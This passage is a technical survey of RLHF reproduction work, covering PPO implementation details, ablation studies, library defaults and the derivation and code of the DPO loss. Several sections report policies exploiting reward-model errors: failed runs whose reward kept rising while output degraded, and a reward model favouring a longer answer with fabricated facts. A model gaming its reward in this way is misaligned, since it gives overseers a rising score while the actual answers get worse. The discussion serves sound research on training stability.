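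The printed totals imply a β of 0.03, the value that Ziegler and colleagues give for this task, so a wrong KL coefficient was not the cause. A translation error was not the cause either, since the logs come from OpenAI's original program. But the model had 124 million parameters instead of the 774 million used in 2019, and part of the Reddit data was missing. The public code also worked only with labels collected in advance, while Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries by collecting new labels as the policy changed. They also warned that results varied considerably from run to run. Any of these could be responsible, and at that price Huang and colleagues did not try them one by one.

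*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an earlier attempt by someone outside OpenAI to improve computer-generated music with OpenAI's approach. The quality did not improve, and the suspected reason was too few human ratings.

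## OpenAI's summarization model and its reproduction in 2024

In March 2024, Huang returned to summarization with new co-authors, and this time the reproduction succeeded. They rebuilt a different model, from a 2020 OpenAI paper in which Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). OpenAI first trained on these summaries and later compared its models' summaries with them. Its labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, versus 43 percent for a model ten times as large without RLHF.

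OpenAI released less for this paper than for the 2019 one. It released the human comparisons, a 1.3B model and the code for running it, but not the training code. In 2023, Huang could plot OpenAI's logs against those from the rewrite of the 2019 code. For the summarization model, the main test was whether the finished models behaved as the paper described.

### Why summaries and not a chat assistant

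Huang and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders had trouble reproducing OpenAI's assistants: subtle implementation details matter, answers are hard to judge, and training runs are long. Summarization eases the last two problems. A two-sentence summary is easier to judge than 800 lines of generated code, because a bad summary usually leaves out something important or gets it wrong. Models also train faster on short texts, so the team could run the pipeline often enough to look for the details that mattered. Even so, reinforcement learning for OpenAI's 6.7B summarizer had taken about 320 GPU-days.

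The reproduction used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at three sizes: 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each size went through the full pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO four times, with a different random seed each time. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries. It read a post with two summaries in random order, one from the model and one from the poster, and picked the one that better covered the important points. No people rated the summaries, so the win rates are only loosely comparable with OpenAI's.

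OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates each for its SFT models and its reward models. It also trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the best. For PPO, Stiennon and colleagues chose learning rates from "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout and reported the results for every seed, including those that failed. The table gives the learning rates in millionths.

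| Stage | OpenAI, 1.3B | OpenAI, 6.7B | Reproduction, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 28.3 | 3 |
| Reward model | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The reproduction used a lower learning rate than any of OpenAI's, in one case by a factor of 21. Training still worked, at least for the two larger models, so OpenAI's exact learning rates were not essential.

### Learning to stop

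A language model stops writing only when it produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so it has to learn from examples that end with one. Many models come without a padding token, and programmers commonly reuse EOS to fill up the shorter rows of a batch. The training loss excludes padding, so it also excludes the real EOS at the end of each summary. The model therefore doesn't learn where a summary ends, and after training it often keeps writing.

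An older version of *PPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's TRL library, sets the padding token to EOS in its introductory example. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, an early 2023 tutorial that set out to reproduce the same OpenAI paper with the trlX library, does the same in its reward model. Huang and colleagues advise against this. They used a separate padding token, and their trained models reliably ended their summaries.

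Reusing EOS as the padding token can also corrupt the reward. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss applies only to the number at EOS. To find that number, the program looks for the first padding token and steps back one place. If EOS is also the padding token, the first match is EOS itself, and stepping back lands on the last token of the text. Huang and colleagues print a 1B reward model's outputs for a summary that ends "leave me alone?": −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at EOS. Reading one place too early gives 0.24 instead of the real score, 0.65, without raising an error.

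The trlX tutorial's reward model also differs from this one in how it computes the loss. The code averages the loss over every token from the point where the two summaries first differ, although according to a comment in it, only the last value before the padding counts. In the tutorial's PPO run, the reward rose and overlap with the posters' summaries fell, as it had for OpenAI. The tutorial includes no preference test, so the effect of these choices on quality is unknown.

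That leaves the summaries in which the policy never produces EOS. The reward model has no meaningful score for them. Huang and colleagues handle this with what they call the EOS trick:

1. The policy always samples 53 tokens, even if EOS comes early. OpenAI's limit was 48, but Pythia's tokenizer splits the same texts into slightly more pieces.
2. The program replaces everything after the first EOS with padding.
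3. The reward model scores the result. If it contains no EOS, the program uses −1 as the score.

Every summary then has a defined score, and the policy has a reason to finish within the limit, though the strength of that reason depends on the scale of the other scores. In two examples that Huang and colleagues print, the 6.9B reward model scores complete summaries by the 1B SFT model at −3.4 and −4.0. An unfinished summary, with its fixed score of −1, would have scored higher than either. The problem was probably small in practice, because the SFT models had already learned to stop. The current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes a safer rule, which subtracts a fixed penalty from an unfinished answer's score instead of replacing it.

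### Long posts, dropout and the value model

Some posts exceed the limit of 512 tokens. The prompt consists of the forum's name, the title, the post and finally "TL;DR:", so dropping the last tokens would remove the cue for a summary. OpenAI's program instead goes back to the last line break in the post and removes the text after it, a rule that Stiennon and colleagues mention in half a sentence. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a prompt of 519 tokens is only seven over the limit, but it loses its whole last paragraph and shrinks to 449 tokens. The remaining text ends with a complete paragraph.

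The placement of spaces also matters because the tokenizer usually treats a word and the space before it as a single token. The prompt therefore has to end right after the colon, and the summary has to begin with a space. If the prompt ended with a space, the model would have to continue from an unusual sequence of tokens.

OpenAI's 2019 team had switched off dropout for policy training, and Huang and colleagues switched it off in all three stages. With dropout on, PPO's probability ratio would no longer start at 1. Suppose the policy generates a token with a probability of 0.50, and dropout then disables a different set of units when the program recomputes the probability, giving 0.62. The ratio is 1.24, already past the clipping threshold of 1.2. If the token has a positive advantage, it contributes nothing to the update, even though the policy hasn't changed. Dropout also makes the KL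 penalty unreliable by adding random differences to it.

The value model is a larger change from the 2019 program, whose value head shared a network with the policy and started at zero. Stiennon and colleagues tested both designs and got higher rewards with a separate network, though it used more memory. A separate network can also start as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The trlX tutorial started its value function from the SFT model instead.

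But the copied network's first predictions are inaccurate. The reward model's outputs before EOS are by-products of training, and Huang and colleagues found them almost always negative. In the example above, the output at the first token is −4.87, while the final score is 0.65. PPO has to train the network to predict the final reward from a partial summary, and the network ends up working like a reward model for each token. Huang and colleagues say the warm start can greatly improve the first policy updates, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

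### Results and two failed runs

GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the posters' own nearly 80 percent of the time. Win rates rose with model size, as they had in 2020, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. OpenAI's 6.7B model had won about 70 percent of its comparisons, but humans judged those. The reproduction is therefore stronger evidence for the trend with model size than for any particular win rate.

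Two of the four 1B runs failed while the training objective kept rising. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so the two runs ended with a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 rated their summaries better than the posters' less than 20 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues found whole sentences in the output with no spaces between the words.

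The 1B reward model agreed with the human choice on only 63 percent of validation comparisons, compared with 69 percent for the 6.9B model. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The win rate may therefore be low partly because GPT-3.5 judged summaries differently from the people who supplied the training data, although hardly anyone would prefer a summary without spaces.

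OpenAI had seen the same kind of failure when Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until a higher reward model score predicted a worse summary. For its main models, OpenAI picked the best of several reward models, which may have offered some protection. Huang and colleagues didn't select among reward models, so the failures remained in their results. Someone who trained a single 1B model would have had a fair chance of getting one of these failed runs. Its reward curve would have looked like success, but the KL divergence and the summaries themselves would have shown signs of the problem.

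### Whitening and the length of summaries

Longer summaries tend to win preference comparisons. OpenAI attributed about a third of the gap between its 6.7B RLHF and supervised models to length. In the reproduction, PPO models also wrote longer summaries than SFT models, and their win rate rose with length. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of the same length relative to the poster's own summary, and the PPO models still beat the SFT models at every length.

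OpenAI's 2019 program whitened the rewards, but the main runs of the 2024 reproduction did not. In runs with whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening, so it seems to have affected length more than quality.

Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortened the summaries. A likely cause is the small penalty that it puts on every token before the last, which adds up differently once lengths vary. Take two equally good summaries of 20 and 40 tokens, each with a reward of 1 on its last token and 0 elsewhere, and leave out the KL penalty and any padding. The 60 rewards have a mean of 0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Whitening them while keeping the mean gives

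$$\text{last token: } \frac{1 - 0.033}{0.18} + 0.033 \approx 5.42, \qquad \text{other tokens: } \frac{0 - 0.033}{0.18} + 0.033 \approx -0.15$$

Before whitening, both summaries had a total reward of 1. After whitening, the short summary has 19 of these small penalties and a total reward of 2.52, while the long one has 39 and a total of −0.52.

### What they had to guess

Huang and colleagues inferred several parts of the pipeline from OpenAI's released model and code. They ran the 1.3B model and noticed that its summaries always stayed below 48 tokens and ended with EOS. From this and the sampling code they worked out the EOS trick, but they write "we suspect" about both the procedure as a whole and the score of −1. They took the −1 from the 2019 work, where Ziegler and colleagues gave that score to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The guess was good enough for the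 reproduction to succeed, but OpenAI may have done something else in 2020.

OpenAI's paper reports 64,832 comparisons, but the public training set has 92,858. Huang and colleagues also found little documentation of the data's numbered batches, although the batches differed greatly. Their 1B reward model agreed with the labelers 51 percent of the time on one batch and 77 percent on another.

Huang and colleagues guessed that PPO had gone through the supervised training posts repeatedly, which would mean about 8.6 passes. They were right that OpenAI reused its posts but wrong about which posts. In the appendix to OpenAI's paper, Stiennon and colleagues write that they used a larger set of 287,790 posts. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so this set could include posts whose own summaries were too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable. After 5 percent were set aside for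 validation, PPO made about 3.7 passes through the rest. Huang and colleagues were cataloguing unwritten implementation details but missed that this one had been published. Their models still reached good win rates with fewer than half as many posts.

Stiennon and colleagues had found that storing weights in 32-bit precision improved reinforcement learning, but they trained their supervised Reddit models with 16-bit weights and report that they forgot to correct this before the human evaluations. They estimate that the correction would have helped the supervised models less than making them 20 percent larger, too little to change the conclusions.

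Hugging Face modeled TRL's PPO trainer on the 2024 paper, and many of the paper's choices became defaults, including the β of 0.05, the learning rate and no reward whitening. In a test with the 1B model, GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the SFT model. By 2026 the trainer had moved to the experimental part of the library. Its manual recommends the penalty for a missing EOS, but users have to switch it on. The default answer length is still 53 tokens for every task, which is the length of the longest Reddit summary under Pythia's tokenizer.

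## Experiments on which PPO details matter

To match OpenAI's results, Huang and colleagues copied every detail they could find, whether or not it made a difference. To learn which details matter, researchers run ablation studies, in which they switch off parts of a program, train again and compare the results. This takes many training runs, so two large studies in 2020 used simulated robots, which need only small neural networks, instead of language models.

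### Clipping versus the rest of the code

PPO replaced an older method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps the KL divergence between the old and new policy below a fixed limit at every update. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, so PPO uses clipping instead, which takes less. PPO also scored higher than TRPO, and researchers generally credited the clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in OpenAI's public PPO code that the TRPO code lacked and that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. The PPO code clips the value predictions, scales and clips the rewards, normalizes and clips the robot's observations, and limits the size of the gradient. It also uses a special scheme for setting the starting weights, tanh activation functions and, on some tasks, a learning rate that falls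 during training.

None of these additions depends on clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They also tested a version of PPO without clipping. The table gives the total reward on three tasks in which a simulated body learns to walk or hop. Each score comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Limit on updates | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
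|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | OpenAI's settings | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | KL limit | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL limit | Best found by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Best found by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

With the additions, PPO beat TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without them, it trailed by 56 on Walker2d and led by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The additions therefore account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, 79 percent on Hopper and 60 percent on Humanoid.

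Engstrom and colleagues summarize the comparison with two measures, one for the effect of the algorithm (AAI) and one for the effect of the additions (ACLI):

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

The additions have the larger effect on every task, for example 557 against 242 on Walker2d. But each measure keeps only the larger of two differences, which hides an exception on Humanoid. There, the additions raised PPO's score by 132 points, while TRPO+ beat PPO by 224. TRPO+ also had an advantage in that comparison, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions and gave it a new schedule for the KL limit, while PPO kept OpenAI's standard configuration.

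PPO without clipping beat PPO without the additions on all three tasks. It did about as well as full PPO on Humanoid but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d, well outside the margin of error. Its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than full PPO's, so smaller steps may have partly made up for the lack of clipping.

Clipping is a weak limit because it has no effect on the first step on a new batch. On Humanoid, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the clipping threshold, as they later did when Huang and colleagues used PyTorch's Adam. The additions also changed how far the policy moved. The KL divergence between successive policies tended to rise throughout training without them, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

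Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine additions in all 16 on-off combinations on Walker2d and Humanoid, with five random seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the starting weights each had a large effect, and only combinations with all three reached the highest scores. Value clipping showed no clear benefit. They didn't have the computing power to test the other five this way.

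### A quarter of a million agents

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design or advantage estimation, and randomized one group at a time while keeping everything else close to OpenAI's configuration. They didn't randomize all the choices at once because a single bad setting can prevent learning, and almost every random combination contains one. In every experiment they also varied the learning rate, since it was likely to interact with the other choices.

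Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three agents with different random seeds for each combination of settings and used the median score. They judged each setting by the 95th percentile of the scores of all combinations that included it. This is roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group.

The importance of the untrained policy, which publications rarely describe, surprised them most. They recommend making the weights of its last layer 100 times smaller than usual, so that the robot's first movements center on zero whatever it observes. Smaller last-layer weights alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. This detail has no direct counterpart in RLHF, where the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model.

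Some of OpenAI's implementation choices hurt performance. Value clipping lowered scores at every threshold tested. OpenAI's program also computes the advantages once per batch and reuses them in every pass, although the value predictions change in the meantime. The PPO paper doesn't mention this reuse, and recomputing the advantages before each pass worked better.

Other effects depended on the simulated robot. Rescaling the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d. If a detail can help one robot and harm another, its effect on a language model is hard to predict. Adam's epsilon, for example, made no difference in the robot experiments but changed the early training of the largest GPT-2 model in the reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code.

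The biggest obstacle to applying these results to RLHF is the difference in how rewards are computed. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several penalties and limits based on KL divergence and found no clear benefit except on HalfCheetah. They suggest that PPO's clipping already keeps successive policies close enough. Their simulator also computes the true reward wherever the robot goes, so they don't need a KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting a reward model's errors, as RLHF does.

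The design could reveal interactions within a group but not between groups, and its scores favored agents that learned quickly over those that only performed well by the end of training. PPO's loss outperformed five alternatives on four of the five robots, but the comparison didn't include TRPO.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which Huang co-wrote before turning to RLHF, instead catalogs the details and links each one to its line of code. It lists 13 general details, nine for Atari games, nine for robots, five for networks with memory and one for actions with several parts. Huang and his co-authors wanted to reproduce OpenAI's program exactly, so they even kept what they considered a mistake in how it handles time limits.

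Huang and his coauthors also found that OpenAI's own revisions had changed the results. On the Atari game Breakout, the original paper reported a score of 275, a 2018 version of the program scored 114, and the final version from 2020 scored 409 in their tests. An outsider who couldn't match the paper's score might therefore have had the algorithm right but been using the wrong revision of the code. One detail, code that presses the fire button to start a game, has no known source. According to conversations they cite, people at OpenAI and DeepMind didn't know where it came from.

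### Rising rewards and worse answers

In July 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance extended these questions to language models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They ran most of their experiments on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. They started with "vanilla" PPO, the basic algorithm without extra stabilizing measures.

The reward rose and the losses stabilized during training, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers correspondingly better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and it used them everywhere. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse. The distribution of rewards had also developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

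The reward model had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. In response to a question about the Chinese gymnast Zou Kai, one answer correctly stated that he was born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model scored a longer answer much higher, even though it stated that he was born in Hunan in 1981 and included a fabricated career to match.

Three other measurements gave better warning than the reward or the losses. The collapsed model's answers became longer, its KL divergence from the SFT model grew, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

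$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A policy that gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. At a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. A sharp fall can therefore mean that the policy has settled into a few stock phrases. All three measurements are cheap because they need no human ratings.

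### What stabilized the language model

Zheng and colleagues then added stabilizing measures and watched how these curves changed. Several results differed from those for robots.

| Detail | Simulated robots | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Large benefit | No visible benefit |
| KL penalty | Little or no help on four of five robots | Essential for long runs |
| PPO's clipping threshold | Best value varied by robot | Little effect |
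| Value clipping | No benefit or harmful | Kept in the final recipe, but could conflict with changes to the advantages |
| Gradient clipping | Small benefit | No visible difference |
| Entropy bonus | Little or no help on four of five robots | Could cause collapse, no better than a KL penalty |

Reward scaling divides the rewards by a running standard deviation. This changes their size, but an exceptional score remains exceptional. Zheng and colleagues got more stable training by also subtracting the mean and clipping the result:

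$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and $\delta$ sets the limit. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a $\delta$ of 0.3, a score of 1.4 becomes 0.2. Scores of 2 and 9 would become 0.5 and 4, but clipping reduces both to 0.3. The policy then gains nothing extra from the patterns that the reward model overrates most, but it also gains nothing from turning a good answer into an excellent one. Even with this tight limit, the warning signs kept rising slowly, so Zheng and colleagues expected a longer run to collapse too.

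The KL penalty worked better. With β at 0.05, training remained stable for much longer, and the answers improved while the policy stayed very close to the SFT model. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had used a β of only 0.001 and found no significant effect. As β increased, reward and drift both fell consistently. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of tokens varied, was much more sensitive to its settings. It needed its own limit, and changing that limit by just 10 percent made training fail.

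How the value model was initialized mattered less than OpenAI's practice might suggest. Training converged to similar results whether the value model began as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model with a random output layer. Training the value model alone before updating the policy helped more. The policy had to start from an SFT model. When Zheng and colleagues started the policy from the pretrained model instead, its language ability deteriorated badly.

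They combined the measures that worked into a recipe called PPO-max:

1. Normalize and clip the rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
2. Subtract a KL penalty at each token.
3. Start the value model from the reward model and train it alone first.
4. Clip the gradients and the value loss.
5. Update on small batches of recent answers.
6. Mix in some ordinary pretraining text.

With this recipe, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model's answer 62 percent of the time and the SFT model's 5 percent, and called the rest ties. The margin was smaller on helpfulness prompts, at 44 to 30 percent. These comparisons didn't include vanilla PPO, so they don't measure how much the recipe improved on it.

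Zheng and colleagues compared their models with ChatGPT only on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. The English model lost 45 percent of its comparisons after SFT and 24 percent after PPO-max training. The Chinese model's losses fell from 37 to 29 percent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models still lagged behind ChatGPT, although their introduction calls them comparable.

Zheng and colleagues judged most of the individual ablations by training curves from one 7-billion-parameter model, without human ratings for each variant. They also say they aimed for stability more than for the best final model. Their experiments provide good evidence that vanilla PPO could fail unnoticed and that a KL penalty helped, but much weaker evidence for the exact combination of details they recommend.

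### From experiments to library defaults

Zheng and colleagues released their code, and other developers built such details into general libraries, which can apply them even for users who have never heard of them. This made PPO know-how less scarce but left PPO as complicated as before, whereas DPO removed the complicated parts.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for training models with 70 billion or more parameters. It lists 11 "implementation tricks" for PPO, citing Engstrom and colleagues. Several also appear in OpenAI's work, such as starting the value model from the reward model. The value model also learns faster than the policy, and early in training the policy's weights stay frozen while the value model trains, much as in PPO-max.

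Hu and colleagues compare OpenRLHF with three rival libraries in a table that includes a row for "PPO Implementation Tricks" alongside rows for hardware and model types. TRL has a tick in that row, but DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat do not. An earlier team had to find these tricks in OpenAI's code, but users could now check for them before choosing a library.

The paper includes a launch script for training a 70-billion-parameter model with PPO on 16 A100 GPUs, in which the user fills in the names of the models and the prompt dataset. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the SFT model on 63.5 percent of 160 prompts. A DPO model reached 60.1 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the test can't show which of the two methods is better. Hu and colleagues credit the tricks and settings for the smooth training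 curves, but didn't switch the tricks off one by one.

In TRL's manual, Hugging Face also tells users that the average probability ratio should stay near 1, and that values such as 2 or 0.1 mean the policy is changing too drastically. The trainer logs the KL divergence and the number of EOS tokens and prints sample answers during training, so newcomers get much of what Huang and colleagues had to build for themselves.

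The library also supplies settings for reproducing particular papers. Its developers annotate many of these settings with the passage each number came from, but sometimes no such passage exists. For the paper that introduced GRPO, a later online method, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* uses settings from a different paper because the original didn't specify its own. For a variant of GRPO, the source for leaving out the KL penalty is a GitHub comment. Once someone has added such a detail to a library, other people don't have to search for it.

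But users can't tell from a default setting why it was chosen. TRL's trainer clips value predictions by default, with a threshold of 0.2, although value clipping brought no benefit in one robot study and did harm in the other. Clipping may help language models, or TRL may have kept it because OpenAI's code had it.

Users also can't safely copy a setting from one library to another. OpenRLHF's script sets β to 0.01 and normalizes the rewards, while TRL defaults to 0.05 and leaves the scores unscaled. The two penalties are equally strong relative to the reward only if those scores have a standard deviation of 5. Zheng and colleagues also found that some changes to the advantages and the value loss conflicted, and advised against combining them.

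TRL's manual says the reward after the KL penalty "should keep going up" if training works as intended. But it also kept going up in the two failed runs of the summarization reproduction, so a rising reward alone doesn't show that training is working.

PPO users are also responsible for their own reward model, and measuring its accuracy, the usual test, is not enough to show whether it will work well in PPO. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when they used the 200-step version.

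## The DPO loss and which PPO details it removes

Software libraries eventually packaged most of PPO's details, while DPO was designed to avoid them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They kept the objective of PPO-based RLHF and derived from it a loss that needs only preference pairs. At that time, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6*, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training language models from human preferences.

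### Deriving the loss

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation begins by solving this problem exactly. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

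Inside the second logarithm is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible answers these products don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them a probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

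$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If β is 0.1, the factors exp(reward/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives three products that add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that sum gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

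Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ answers of 53 tokens. PPO therefore approaches the best policy by sampling answers and adjusting their probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula around, to express the reward in terms of the best policy. For any policy $\pi$, let $h_\pi(x,y)$ be the log ratio, meaning the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then

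$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, β times the log ratio is −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Each value is lower than the true reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 0.103 here. The best policy and the reference model therefore determine all the rewards, up to one constant per prompt. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

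The third step brings in the human judgments through the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The model assumes that every answer has a single hidden score and the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C equally often, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. It cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. PPO-based RLHF makes the same assumption in its reward model's loss.

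The last step is a subtraction. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. That leaves a preference probability with nothing in it but the best policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

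The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for rankings of more than two answers, but people use it much less, as Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### The code and one worked pair

In PyTorch, the loss takes four lines:

```python
chosen_shift = policy_chosen - ref_chosen
rejected_shift = policy_rejected - ref_rejected
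margin = beta * (chosen_shift - rejected_shift)
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

Each of the four inputs is the log probability of a whole answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues printed their version of the loss in an appendix. They used a β of 0.1 (0.5 for summarization), batches of 64 pairs, and a learning rate that rises to one millionth over the first 150 steps. PyTorch's ready-made version, *DPOLoss*, also sets β to 0.1 by default and has an option that softens the loss in case some preference labels are wrong.

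Suppose β is 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, the policy's log-probability is 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher for the chosen answer and 3 nats lower for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the implied probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the implied probability is 0.50, and the loss is 0.69.

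The example also shows how β restrains the policy without a separate penalty. A preference probability of 0.90 requires a margin of 2.2. The two log ratios must therefore differ by 22 nats when β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5. A higher β lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what one update does:

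$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, β times the log ratio. The second bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the policy's ranking is. It starts at 0.50 for every pair and falls to 0.38 in the worked example. If the policy had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.62. At a margin of 2.2 it is 0.10, so pairs that the policy has learned contribute little.

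The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight, so without it nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which omits the weight and just raises the log probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Given Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" for the rest of its output.

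The paper's appendix swaps the two answers inside this formula's weight by mistake, which would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Someone who programmed the appendix's version would train a worse model, but hardly anyone programs the gradient by hand, because PyTorch computes it from the loss. PPO programmers also get their gradients automatically, but they still have to build the rewards and advantages themselves, and the sign error in Huang and colleagues' worked example would have done harm there.

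### What becomes of the PPO details

The table takes the details from the earlier reproductions and ablation studies and lists what happens to each under DPO.

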